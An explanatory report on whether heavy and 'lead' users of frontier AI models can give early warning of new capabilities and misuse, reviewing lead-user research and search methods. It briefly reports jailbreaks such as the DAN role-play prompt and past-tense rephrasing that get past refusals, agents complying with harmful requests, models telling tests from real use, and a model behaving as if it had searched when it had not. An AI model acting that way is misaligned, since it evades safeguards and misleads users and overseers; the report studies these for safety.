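# Studying power users of frontier AI models to anticipate misuse and unexpected capabilities

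## What it would mean for heavy users to give early warning

Power users of AI are among its heaviest users, measured by how much they send to a model or by the depth of the work they do with it. Studying them is one proposed way to anticipate what a model will be able to do and how people will abuse it, on the theory that their habits today will be common later. The theory applies both to useful discoveries, such as a way to make a model finish a long programming job without help, and to tricks like the "DAN" prompt of 2023, which told ChatGPT to play a character free of its rules.

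### Models, safeguards and elicitation

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The same model can draft a letter, translate it, write software and explain a blood test. Developers safeguard these models by training them to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and closing the accounts of people they catch committing crimes. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks take no technical skill. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough.

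An agent is an AI model with tools that let it take actions, such as creating files, using websites or handing parts of a job to other agents. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same models do as chatbots, so a safeguard that works in conversation may fail once the model has tools.

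Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it has. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, and its paper *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques: telling the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, keeping the best of several attempts, and having copies of the model criticise each other's work. AISI cites research estimating that the gains are comparable to those from a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing power used for training.

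Models can also do more when they use more computing power on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested agents with increasing budgets of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. It estimated a time horizon for hacking tasks, meaning the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, as when it runs code or tries out an attack. If so, people who use many tokens per task should be furthest ahead of everyone else in programming, mathematics and hacking, and should have less of an advantage where feedback is weak.

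### What tests before release leave out

Before a release, developers run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between such results and behaviour in real use. The gap arises partly because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and partly because no developer can list in advance all the situations a general-purpose model will encounter. In one study they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, even though their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

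Testers also have to guess how people will behave. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes this as a limit of all evaluation before release, and recommends study after release to catch novel uses. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do describes only one test set-up unless it explains how the tester elicited the ability. Together, a model's users try far more prompts, tools and ways of working than any test team could, but it is hard to know which users to watch.

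### Most use, most skill, most need

The people who use a model most are the easiest to find, because developers count tokens. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines a power user as one at the 95th percentile of ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who uses seven times as much of the model's reasoning as the median subscriber. But a high count can mean very little, because it doesn't distinguish productive work from attempts to climb a ranking. Roytburg (2026), in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'*, relayed a Financial Times report that Amazon employees were running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard of token use. Some employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated, and Amazon has since closed the leaderboard. At Meta, an employee built a similar ranking that awarded titles such as "Token Legend" (Munis, 2026). Yet Meta's technology chief, Andrew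 Bosworth, has said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and became five to ten times as productive.

Skilled users can get more out of the same model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two trials with doctors. In the first, from 2024, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. The later trial kept the model, cases and scoring but changed the procedure. Doctor and model assessed each case independently, and the model then wrote a synthesis. This raised accuracy to 82–85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources.

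Practice may build this kind of skill. Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 4 percentage points more often than newer users, after controlling for task, model, type of use and country. However, Claude itself judged whether a conversation succeeded. The data also excluded people who had tried Claude and given up, so the gap may partly arise because people who succeed with Claude are more likely to keep using it.

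Lead users are ahead because of what they need. Eric von Hippel (1986), of MIT's Sloan School of Management, proposed studying them to remedy a weakness in market research in fast-moving fields. His book *The Sources of Innovation* (1988) defines lead users as those who face a need months or years before most of a market does and who stand to benefit significantly from a solution. Neither condition concerns the amount of use. OpenAI profiles a possible example, Mark Jeffrey, an IT professional in Belgium who received a cancer diagnosis in 2024. Jeffrey used ChatGPT to interpret lab results, translate medical reports between three languages and understand reimbursement rules, then arranged an extra treatment with a Belgian prescription and a pickup in Germany. Jeffrey clearly stood to benefit significantly, but OpenAI gives no figure for how much Jeffrey used the model. OpenAI also wrote the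 profile to promote wider adoption, and it cannot show that other patients will follow.

Von Hippel's method also requires researchers to name a trend before they can identify who is ahead on it. In a study of software for designing circuit boards, he and Glen Urban chose the rising density of components on a board, then looked for firms that already designed very dense ones. A general-purpose model has no single dimension like that on which to rank its users. Someone may be far ahead in running agents unattended overnight but ordinary in every other use, so "lead user" makes sense only for a particular practice.

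### The claim and its tests

The claim under test is that many others will later do what these users do now. Von Hippel's argument for it starts with how habit limits people's thinking. He cites experiments in which people who had just seen a paper clip holding papers together were less likely to think of bending it into a hook. Lead users have the same limitation, but the conditions familiar to them "lie in the future for most", so he proposed them as a "need-forecasting laboratory". *Democratizing Innovation* (von Hippel, 2005) plots the number of people who feel a need over time. At the early end of the curve, only the lead users' own prototypes exist, and commercial versions arrive later. A chain of prompts would fit the curve if a user assembled it by hand and a developer later built it into its product.

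Heavy users would give early warning only if they found a technique before anyone else did. That is hard to establish in AI because developers' own staff are such heavy users. By OpenAI's figures, its average employee uses 15 times as much of the model's reasoning as the median subscriber, and about twice as much as a power user. If staff had the technique first, outsiders can still learn from watching users, but the developer learns nothing new.

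The practice must then spread to many people, and an observer should decide in advance how many that is. Anthropic's data give some reason to doubt that practices spread this way. The tasks with the longest-standing users included AI research, revising manuscripts and raising money for start-ups, while the newest users favoured haikus, sports scores and food for parties, so later adopters were evidently not just repeating what the early ones did. But the data cover a single week in February 2026, and today's newcomers may take up the harder uses in time.

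Lead time is the period between a practice's first appearance among early users and its spread to many others, but observers can use only the part that remains after they notice the practice. If a trick appears in January, an observer notices it in March and it is common by June, the lead time is five months, but only three are left in which to act. Von Hippel wrote of lead times of months or years. Bengio and colleagues describe the best AI systems as improving significantly from month to month, and a new model can make a laborious technique pointless before it spreads widely.

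Two ratios measure how far to trust the signals. Precision is the share of heavy users' new practices that later spread. Recall is the share of all practices that spread that heavy users had shown first. Suppose, with invented figures, that heavy users show 40 new practices in a year and 10 of them spread, while 25 practices spread in all. Precision is 10/40, or 25%, and recall is 10/25, or 40%. An observer could raise recall by treating every oddity as a signal, but this would produce many more false alarms. Precision also needs a baseline. If a quarter of the practices of randomly chosen users spread too, singling out heavy users has not improved prediction; if only one in fifty does, 25% is a strong result. Neither ratio can be calculated from collections of famous user discoveries, because they include the 10 successes but omit the 30 practices that did not spread and the 15 that spread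 from elsewhere.

Even a correct and timely warning adds nothing if the developer would have known anyway, and developers have become better at predicting problems themselves. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested a prediction method on OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They took real conversations with an existing model, cut each one off before a reply, had the newer model write that reply, and counted the misbehaviour. When the rate of a fault later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method had predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the faults where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time, against 54% for the prompts.

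The method was weaker on exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming nothing would change. It also underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

More important for the study of power users, the method replays what people asked of an earlier model, so it cannot show what they will attempt once a model gains a new ability. Williams and colleagues' main tests also left out business accounts, the coding tool Codex and the interface programmers use to build on the models. They warn that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million. Heavy users have the best chance of telling a developer something new about the areas this method covers poorly, which are novel uses, rare uses and work with agents.

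### Why capability and misuse need separate verdicts

People often share useful techniques openly. Users of the statistics program Stata set up websites to share tests they have written, which others can download and improve. Von Hippel describes how the company's staff visit these sites, see which tests interest many people and develop commercial versions. But someone who has found a profitable fraud has good reason to keep it secret, since publicity brings competitors and gets the account closed. Bengio and colleagues find that individual cases of harm from criminal use of AI-generated content are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and how severe these harms are remains limited. Without such data, the total amount of misuse is unknown, so nobody can calculate recall for it.

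Blocking also distorts precision. If a developer notices a new scam among a few skilled users and shuts it down within a week, the scam never spreads, and the calculation above counts the warning as a false alarm. To score warnings fairly, researchers have to count such cases separately or study models that people can download and run themselves, where the developer has no accounts to close.

Even so, experience with GPT-3 gives a reason to watch real misuse. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) explains that the company had focused its defences on risks such as misleading political content and malicious software, but went on to stop hundreds of actors with a much wider range of aims, including spam for dubious medical products and the role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped output length to hinder long misleading articles, but a pilot study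 found that the caps had little effect on policy violations. The company did not report whether the people it stopped were heavy users, so the episode supports watching misuse in general more than watching any one group.

The two kinds of forecast also differ in the consequences of a mistake. A developer that overlooks a clever new technique can copy it a few months later, but a serious attack may do its damage the first time it succeeds, before anyone imitates it. How widely a misuse has spread is therefore a poor measure of its importance, and investigating many false alarms is justified.

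## How to find lead users

Lead users need not be heavy users, so a developer can't find them by sorting accounts by token use. Even among enthusiasts, activity is a weak guide to who is a lead user. *Quick identification of lead user innovations via semantic analysis of web postings* (Kaulartz and von Hippel, 2018) cites a study of an online community in which only 22% of the most active members had lead-user characteristics. *Mountaineering* (Mäkinen, Helminen and colleagues, 2013) found that people in Finland who had made inventive changes to their ground-source heat pumps posted only moderately often on an owners' forum. Researchers have therefore developed searches based on surveys, personal referrals and the text that users post online.

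### Screening

Screening means measuring every member of a population and keeping those who score highest. The searcher needs a list, such as a customer database, and asks everyone on it how early they encountered a need and how much they would gain from a solution. The resulting ranking includes ordinary members, so the searcher can see how far ahead the top people are.

The rarer lead users are, the more people a researcher must screen to find each one. Mäkinen and colleagues cite a study by Christian Lüthje, who screened 2,043 people to find 22 lead users, about 93 for each one. Screening also fails where no list of people exists. When the Finnish team looked for inventive owners of solar water heaters, it could not define a population to survey. An AI developer does have a list of accounts, but one person may hold several, and the list leaves out anyone who runs a downloaded model at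 home.

### Pyramiding

Pyramiding is a way to find the people who know most about a topic. The searcher starts with a few people who have a strong interest in it, asks each of them to name someone who knows more than they do, and repeats the question with each person named until the answers stop leading to anyone more expert. It is a variant of snowballing, in which sociologists find more members of a hard-to-reach group by asking known members to name others like themselves.

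In *Pyramiding*, von Hippel, Franke and Prügl (2009) compared the method with screening in four experiments. Because they had also screened the groups, they knew who the top experts were and could count how many interviews a chain of referrals took to reach them. On average, pyramiding found the most expert person after interviewing 28.4% of the group, and one of the top three after 15.9%, whereas screening requires interviewing everyone. An early-warning programme needs several well-placed informants more than it needs the single best one, so the lower figure is more relevant.

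*Identifying valuable users as informants for innovation processes* (Stockstrom, Goduscheit and colleagues, 2016) repeated the comparison with 942 children in 42 school classes. Pyramiding was again significantly more efficient at finding rare individuals, and its advantage grew with population size. It worked even though many children referred the searcher to someone they were not close to. Mäkinen and colleagues describe an earlier draft of the study, in which the researchers collected the pupils' answers and simulated 13,188 search chains through them. Pyramiding took 31% of the effort of screening on average, and was more efficient when others could easily see the trait.

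Pyramiding should therefore work better than screening when the trait is rare and visible to other people and the population is too large to survey cheaply. If any of these conditions fails, screening is the better choice. Many uses of AI are hard to observe. A colleague may know that someone is good with agents but not that the person leaves them running all night. Screening is also necessary for measuring how common a practice is.

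The school experiment also leaves out refusals, which are a large obstacle in real searches. A simulated chain uses answers that the researchers already have, so nobody declines an interview. Mäkinen and colleagues invited 30 people from a forum on wood-pellet heating, and 13 agreed. Those 13 gave the names of four new people, two of whom agreed to talk but could suggest nobody further. In the search for inventive owners of solar water heaters, 11 of the 19 people invited accepted. They named 15 new people, but only two of them gave an interview. Replies sometimes took weeks or months.

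These delays matter to a disagreement about how selective a search should be. Stockstrom and colleagues explore whether searchers can save effort by choosing promising starting points and abandoning weak chains early. Mäkinen and colleagues doubt that a searcher should follow only the most promising person, who may never reply. In another search, for teachers who used online media in new ways, they found a starting point late that led them to a lead user they would probably have missed otherwise. A team with a deadline is safer running several chains at once, even if this means more interviews.

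Referrals can also lead to people outside the original field, whom a survey of existing customers cannot reach. Von Hippel's example is antilock brakes, which engineers developed for aircraft because landing a heavy plane demands far more of its brakes than driving does. Car makers later adopted the idea. *Crossing domain-specific boundaries in search of innovation* (Poetz and Prügl, 2010) analysed 1,147 interviews from eight lead-user projects. More than a third of the interviewees who gave a valid referral pointed to a related field previously unknown to the searching organisation.

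Kaulartz and von Hippel say a pyramiding project usually takes a skilled team of four about four months. The interviewers have to know the subject, because experts expect to learn something in return for their time.

Social network data may help a team decide whom to approach first. Kratzer, Lettl and colleagues (2016), in *The Social Network Position of Lead Users*, measured betweenness centrality, which counts how many of the shortest paths between other people in a network run through a person. People score highly if they link groups that otherwise have little contact. In data from company projects, 126 lead users scored higher than 141 other people. However, the companies had found those lead users by pyramiding, which follows social connections and so favours the well connected. The same pattern appeared among 267 adolescents in school groups, whose self-ratings avoid that problem. People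 who bridge groups therefore look like good starting points, but a high score doesn't prove that someone is a lead user.

### Questionnaires that measure "lead userness"

However searchers find a candidate, they need to test whether that person is a lead user. *Measuring Lead Userness* (Paulus, Jordanow and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 articles that measured this trait and found that 23 treated it as a single quantity, although von Hippel's definition has two conditions. On the paper's own scale, respondents rate 30 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Fifteen statements measure whether a person is ahead of the trend, and the other 15 measure how much the person expects to benefit.

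Each half has three parts, each with five statements. Being ahead of the trend consists of *ideas* (devising solutions before most people do), *information* (learning about developments early) and *experience* (having modified a product before similar versions were available). Expected benefit consists of *problems* with existing products, *needs* that the market doesn't yet meet, and *gains* the person expects from a solution. With AI, someone who wrote a program to restart stalled agents before any product did would score on experience. Someone who keeps losing a night's work to stalled agents would score on problems, even if they had built nothing.

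To test how well the scale predicts innovation, Paulus and colleagues gave it and seven older scales to 196 members of a consumer panel, with questions about smartphones. The new scale explained more of the variation in both past innovation and intention to innovate than any of the older ones. But respondents reported both outcomes in the same questionnaire, and nobody checked later whether they had built anything. The scale also includes items about past modifications, so it overlaps with the past innovation it is supposed to explain. Paulus and colleagues reply that their items count only modifications made before comparable solutions existed, whereas the outcome covers innovation at any time, but this difference only reduces the overlap.

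In a separate test, other people said they would pay more for smartphone, e-bike and refrigerator concepts from people the scale had identified as lead users than for concepts from regular consumers. This is better evidence that the scale identifies useful informants, though the test measured what people said they would pay, not what they bought.

A shorter version of the scale has six statements, one for each part. It explained 35% and 40% of the variation in the two innovation measures, compared with 45% and 51% for the full scale, which is a reasonable loss when an interviewer has little time. Paulus and colleagues also treat lead userness as a state that a person can enter and leave. Because AI models improve from month to month, searchers would need to repeat the questions often.

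### Searching what users write

Researchers can find candidates through online posts when no list of users exists. Pajo, Verhaegen and colleagues (2014), in *Lead User Identification through Twitter*, searched Twitter for people who discussed camera lenses, using pairs of words such as "lens" and "glass". They contacted 1,330 accounts over five months, and 107 people (8%) completed a questionnaire of 31 statements. The researchers classed 12 respondents as lead users for scoring above the sample average on all five traits measured: dissatisfaction with existing products, product knowledge, experience of use, influence on others' opinions and being ahead of the trend.

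Twelve out of 1,330 is 0.9%, close to the 1.1% that Lüthje found by screening. The criteria and products differed, and many Twitter accounts belong to institutions or spammers, but the keyword search had no obvious advantage. Using the average as a cut-off is also questionable, because some people may score above average on everything even in a group with no real lead users.

Kaulartz and von Hippel searched for innovations first, then for the people behind them. They tried this on kiteboarding, in which a kite pulls a rider across the water on a board. Software collected posts from open websites, and successive filters left few enough for a person to read.

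| Stage | What the team kept | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | English posts about kiteboarding from 9,617 websites | 234,017 posts |
| Filter for innovation | Language about inventing, home-made equipment and solving problems | 6,065 posts |
| Filter for first-hand accounts | The same language with words such as "I" or "we" | 453 posts |
| Expert reading | Equipment by users that did something new | 26 innovations |

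Choosing the filter's keywords took most of the skill. More than half of the relevant posts never mentioned kiteboarding, because enthusiasts on a specialist forum take the subject for granted. One rider wrote only that a "chickenloop", the rubber loop that attaches the kite's control bar to the harness, had twisted again. The analyst therefore worked with an expert in the sport, who read 100 or 200 of the posts that each trial filter let through and suggested changes. When the analysts interpreted posts alone, experts repeatedly told them they had misunderstood the problem. A language model could now read all 234,017 posts without a keyword filter, but someone who knows the field would still have to check its judgements.

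The 26 innovations included a seat for disabled riders and a kiteless board with an electric motor and an underwater wing. In the final step, the team measured interest by counting posts and Google searches over time. Discussion of the electric board first rose sharply in the last quarter of 2015, while searches began to rise in the first quarter of 2017. Someone watching the forums would have had about five quarters' notice of wider interest, although the team analyzed the trend in 2018, after it had happened.

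*Next-generation consumer innovation search* (von Hippel and Kaulartz, 2021) describes the target of this method as a "need-solution pair", meaning a problem together with what a user has done about it. The need may be one that nobody had defined before. The method suits general-purpose AI models because the searcher doesn't have to choose a trend in advance, as a pyramiding team must.

The method is also attractively fast. Kaulartz and von Hippel estimate that a full-time analyst and a part-time expert could complete such a study in about a week, compared with four people and four months for a pyramiding project. They base this estimate mainly on the kiteboarding case. They also accept that a team can never be sure it has found every innovation in the text and has to stop when it has enough. The choice of sites matters too, since specialist forums and other niche sites supplied over 90%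 of the content, while Twitter and Facebook contributed little. This may be one reason why the camera-lens study found so few people for its effort.

### An illustrative search for people who leave agents unattended

The following hypothetical design shows how the methods could work together. Its numbers are invented unless a source is given. Suppose a team wants to find people who let AI agents run unattended, to learn what they delegate and what goes wrong. The team first defines the practice as letting an agent act for eight hours or more, at least once a week, without anyone reading or approving its actions, on work whose result the person needs. The last condition applies von Hippel's requirement that lead users stand to benefit, and it excludes someone who leaves an agent running to climb a leaderboard.

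The team begins with 20 people, called seeds, from sources that overlap little. It finds five by searching posts for "I" or "my" together with phrases such as "ran overnight". Another five maintain free software for running agents, five use agents in work far from programming, such as accounting or laboratory research, and five come from a random sample of agent users. At least seven of the 20 work mainly in a language other than English. If people agree to interviews at the same rate as the wood-pellet users, 13 in 30, the team must send about 46 invitations to get 20 interviews.

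To get referrals, the interviewer asks each interviewee, "Who lets an agent work for longer than you do without checking on it?" and explains that they can name people they know only by reputation. The interviewer also asks who does this without writing about it, and who in another line of work has a harder version of the same problem. A web developer might name a biologist whose agents sort microscope images all weekend. The biologist might name an observatory engineer who uses no AI agents but has spent years making telescopes run safely unattended. Interviewees who don't want to give a name can forward an invitation instead.

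A chain ends when two people in a row can't name anyone further ahead, or when it returns to people the team has already interviewed. If someone doesn't reply within two weeks, the interviewer asks the referrer for another name. The whole search ends after ten consecutive interviews reveal no new practice, or after 80 interviews in total. The team reserves ten of the 80 for starting points that turn up late. Mäkinen and colleagues stopped two of their searches once they had the five lead users they needed for a workshop. That rule would be wrong here, because the sixth person might be the only one with a dangerous practice.

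People may exaggerate how long they leave agents alone, so the team asks for records of each person's last three runs that show when a human last intervened, when the agent stopped and what it produced. These records distinguish an agent that worked all night from one that stalled after ten minutes. The team also asks 200 randomly chosen agent users the same questions. If the people found through referrals do not leave agents alone for longer than the top few in the random sample, the referrals have probably led to well-known people rather than to those who leave agents alone longest.

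The last step is to estimate how many people the search has missed. Suppose referrals find 12 people who qualify, a separate text search finds 10, and four people are on both lists. The text search found 4 of the 12, or one third. If it also found one third of everyone who qualifies, the total is 10 ÷ (4/12) = 30. The two lists contain 18 different people, so about 12 are missing. This calculation assumes that being on one list does not make a person more likely to be on the other. In practice, well-known people tend to appear on both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. This problem was severe in the wood-pellet search, where the names that came up in the first interviews were already in the forum posts, but the interviewees came from the same forum. The overlap was therefore little help in judging whether the search had missed inventors elsewhere.

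### Fame, secrecy, language and closed platforms

Referrals favour well-known people. When Mäkinen and colleagues searched for inventive users of solar panels, the two people named most often were central figures in the solar business, and neither knew of a relevant lead user. The equivalent in AI might be someone whose demonstrations of agents draw a large audience. Social distance makes the problem worse. *The World Might Be Small, but Not for Everyone*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports on research by Morten Hansen, Joel Podolny and Jasjit Singh, who tracked how employees of a global company searched for knowledge through chains of contacts. The title of their working paper lists two impediments, being outside the dominant group and people's preference for contacts like themselves. A chain that starts among prominent programmers may therefore never reach a nurse who has found an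 unusual use for the same model. This is why the design above uses seeds from different occupations.

Secrecy mostly affects text searches. Kaulartz and von Hippel recommend their method mainly for consumer goods, because companies tend to keep innovations to themselves for profit. They cite research in which 91% of consumers who innovated said money was not their motive, and such people lose nothing by posting what they made. Someone running a profitable fraud has reason to keep the method secret. Referrals can reach some people who avoid publicity, and researchers have used snowballing to study drug users and pickpockets. But naming a more skilled fraudster could expose both people to arrest, so researchers would need a credible way to protect their informants. Even then, they might hear only about minor offences.

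The kiteboarding study included only posts in English, because its analysts expected trouble with technical posts in other languages. A search for lead users of AI with the same restriction would miss all posts in Chinese, Hindi or Spanish. Machine translation makes these posts easier to include, but every language has slang as obscure as "chickenloop", so the team would need an expert for each language.

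Text searches cannot cover private chat groups, company workspaces or sites that forbid automated collection, and interviewers can enter only if a member lets them in. Searches and referrals will both miss a person who works alone, posts nothing and has no reputation. The model developer's usage records may still cover that person, unless they downloaded the model and run it on their own computer.

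## How well lead users have predicted markets in other fields

Finding lead users is worthwhile only if other people later want what those users have. Most of the evidence on this comes from companies looking for new products, and von Hippel is an author of the three best-known studies. All three support the method, but they measured how attractive lead users' ideas were, not whether the ideas later spread.

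### Circuit-board design software

Urban and von Hippel (1988), in *Lead User Analyses for the Development of New Industrial Products*, ran the first test on software for laying out printed circuit boards, which hold and connect a device's chips. They sent a questionnaire to about 178 people who used or managed such software, and 136 replied. They placed each firm on the trend towards denser boards by asking how many layers its boards had, how narrow the wiring was and whether it soldered parts directly onto the surface. They estimated how much each firm stood to gain by asking whether it had built its own design software, how satisfied it was with commercial products, how early it had started using such software and how innovative it considered itself.

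The researchers then used cluster analysis, which groups respondents with similar answers. One group of 38 looked like lead users. Their boards averaged 7.1 layers, against 4.0 for everyone else, and they had adopted design software seven years earlier. Of these users, 87% had built their own software, compared with 1% of the others. Suppliers had told the researchers that this would be rare because of the cost, yet one firm had put more than 25 person-years into its system.

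The gap between those two percentages is largely a product of the method, because the researchers used home-built software as one of the measures for forming the groups. It was also the strongest marker of membership. When they divided the respondents into three groups instead of two, everyone in the lead-user group had built their own software and nobody in the other two had. In this study, "lead user" comes close to meaning "someone whose firm built its own software". Later papers still cite the gap as evidence that lead users innovate far more than other people.

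Experts from five lead-user firms met to specify the best system possible with existing technology, using only features that at least one of them already had working. The system they specified could simulate a board's electrical, mechanical and thermal behaviour and handle up to 20 layers. The researchers then sent people one-page descriptions of three systems, labelled only J, K and L, and asked them to compare these with the software they already used. Seventeen lead users and 43 other users took part.

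| System | First choice of lead users | First choice of other users | Other users' probability of buying at $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software they already used | 7.7% | 11.1% | not asked |
| Best commercial system | 0% | 2.8% | 23.9% |
| Lead users' concept | 92.3% | 80.5% | 51.2% |
| System for curved boards | 0% | 5.6% | 29.9% |

Ordinary users clearly liked the concept, and respondents as a whole preferred it to the best commercial system even at twice the price. The survey included the curved-board system to check whether respondents would praise anything new. A lead user had built that system to fit boards into cramped products such as telephone handsets, and its low score shows that a lead user's working invention may interest hardly anyone else.

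Urban and von Hippel write that they "did not compare the quality of lead user product concepts" with concepts from a group of other users, although Kaulartz and von Hippel describe the study as a comparison between ideas from lead users and ideas from conventional market research. The study compared the lead users' concept with existing products and one specialised system, so a panel of ordinary engineers might also have produced a wish list that beat them. No one built the lead users' system and put it on sale.

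### Sales forecasts at 3M

The American manufacturer 3M turned to lead users because too many of its new products were small improvements on old ones. *Creating breakthrough innovations by implementing the Lead User methodology* (Olson and Bakke, 2004) describes a 3M project that began in 1996 to find a better disposable surgical drape, the sheet that keeps infection from spreading during an operation. After visiting hospitals in Malaysia, Indonesia, Korea and India, the team realised that many could not afford drapes at any likely price, and changed its goal to cheap infection control of any kind. Useful advice came from veterinary surgeons, who operate on hairy, unwashed animals without insurance, and from Hollywood make-up artists, who know how to stick things to skin without irritating it. The team proposed three product lines, including an antibacterial coating for medical instruments.

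*Performance Assessment of the Lead User Idea-Generation Process for New Product Development* (Lilien, Morrison and colleagues, 2002) compared five funded ideas from lead-user projects with 42 funded ideas that the same divisions had generated in other ways. The lead-user ideas had average forecast sales of $146 million in their fifth year, against $18 million for the others. All five lead-user ideas were for major new product lines, as was one of the other 42.

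The eightfold difference is based on 3M's own sales forecasts, not actual sales, and people who have spent months on an ambitious project have reasons to expect a lot from it. Yamashiro and Akimoto (2016), in *Reviewing the Usefulness of Lead User Method*, judge the study unreliable because its measure of performance is subjective, and complain that many researchers have cited it without examining it closely. Olson and Bakke credit the coating with opening up a $2 billion market, but that figure is the size of the market, not 3M's earnings from it.

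The two sets of projects also had different aims, since the lead-user teams were looking for breakthroughs and much ordinary product development is meant to produce modest improvements. Some of the gap may therefore come from telling a team to look for a breakthrough and giving it months to find one. The comparison covered only funded ideas, so it doesn't show how many lead-user ideas 3M turned down.

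### Which part of the definition matters

Franke, von Hippel and Schreier (2005), in *Finding commercially attractive user innovations*, tested the two conditions in the lead-user definition separately, using questionnaires from 456 members of 15 online kite surfing communities. The sport was moving towards more radical jumps, so they measured how far ahead a rider was by the height, duration and difficulty of the rider's own jumps. They measured expected benefit by asking about problems that existing equipment did not solve.

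Riders' skill correlated only weakly (0.14) with their need for new equipment, so many of the best riders had little use for it. Of the respondents, 140 reported an idea for improving equipment. Six experts from the kite business accepted 88 of the ideas as meaningful innovations and picked out 26 as highly attractive.

Riders who were further ahead of the trend, or who expected more benefit from innovating, were more likely to have innovated. Among riders who had, those further ahead tended to have more attractive innovations, while expected benefit had practically no effect. A one-unit rise on the measure of being ahead multiplied the odds of a highly attractive idea by about 3.9, after controlling for expected benefit, technical skill and contacts in the sport. Knowing people who could help with equipment mattered about as much as being ahead.

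This is the most useful of the three studies for early warning because it compares people who are further ahead of a trend with people who are less far ahead. If the result carries over, frustration with existing tools predicts who will invent something, and being ahead of a trend predicts whose inventions other people will want. The respondents surfed 64 days a year on average, but Franke and colleagues did not test whether those who surfed more had better ideas.

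The study's weak point is its reliance on experts, who rarely agreed on which ideas were most outstanding. Their agreement was 0.12 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Disagreement like this usually hides a real relationship instead of creating a false one, so it doesn't account for the result, but it does make the experts a poor substitute for a market. Respondents said that other people already used 13% of the ideas and that another 13% were already on sale. Almost half had not got beyond a plan or a mental picture. The study therefore collected some data on actual spread, but its tests used the experts' opinions. All the predictors together explained 21% of the variation in how attractive the experts found an idea.

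### Companies that tried the method and stopped

Olson and Bakke also followed two Norwegian companies that gave up the method. Cinet, which supplied computers and software to businesses, recruited 16 lead users from its own customers, and they contributed 30 product concepts. Cinet showed the concepts to 15 routine users in each of two product categories. Over 90% said they would buy one and pay 5–10% extra for it. The company put more than three-quarters of the ideas into its next products, but never ran another lead-user study.

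The reasons were organizational and had little to do with the quality of the ideas. Within months nearly everyone on the team had left, and nobody had taught their successors the method. Cinet's engineers preferred talking to other engineers, and management didn't reward them for talking to customers. The company had also never measured whether the new ideas increased its sales or profits, so nobody could argue that the work had paid off. For the same reason, the case cannot show whether the lead users predicted anything.

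The telephone company Telenor had a more disappointing result. Consultants ran most of its lead-user project in 2001 and 2002, and identified 22 consumer trends by interviewing Telenor's staff, without a workshop of outside experts. A single workshop with lead users, on broadband services, produced 72 ideas. Telenor's engineers had already researched or discussed most of what emerged from the project. The project team already knew the few ideas that became products, and found most of the others uninteresting or too vague to pursue.

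Some of these ideas may have been good forecasts, since Telenor did go on to make the products, but they were worthless as warnings because the company already knew about them. The way the project began probably contributed, because when a company's own employees choose the trends, the people it then finds are likely to be ahead in directions the company is already watching. An AI developer that looked for lead users only on trends its staff had named could expect the same result.

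*Organisational adoption of the lead user method* (Hannukainen, Mäkinen and Hyysalo, 2017) found a similar pattern at two more companies. Both had run successful pilots and said they intended to continue, but neither used the method regularly afterwards. Staff turnover was again a cause, along with the time the work took and the difficulty of passing on the skill. Even 3M may have come to use the method less. It was still using it when Olson and Bakke wrote, but Innovation Vista's *The Tragic Near-Death of Efficiency Lemmings · 6-Sigma at 3M* quotes von Hippel as saying that the projects "took a backseat" once the company adopted Six Sigma, a programme for making operations more efficient. However, Kaulartz and von Hippel cite a 2007 survey in which about 24% of producers claimed to use lead-user methods and regarded them as effective.

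When companies abandon the method, that is better evidence that it is hard to sustain than that it fails, since staff turnover would hurt any slow technique that depends on skilled people. An early-warning programme has to run for years, and companies have struggled to repeat the exercise even once.

### Attractive ideas and accurate forecasts

An attractive idea may not spread, because it costs too much to make, a rival arrives first or the problem it solves disappears. The studies above measured whether ordinary users liked an idea, whether a company expected to sell it and whether experts admired it. These are reasonable early indicators, but testing a forecast requires a date and a later count of how many people took up the practice. Nobody made that count for the circuit-board concept, although board designers could have said in 1990 whether they were using it.

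Research that starts from finished products comes closer to measuring spread. Urban and von Hippel cite earlier work by von Hippel in which users had developed 82% of the commercialised scientific instruments he studied and 63% of the innovations in equipment for making semiconductors and electronic subassemblies. These figures resemble recall. They can't be used to calculate precision because they leave out the instruments that scientists built and nobody copied. They also cover users in general, not lead users specifically, and von Hippel identified the inventors in hindsight, which is much easier than picking them out beforehand.

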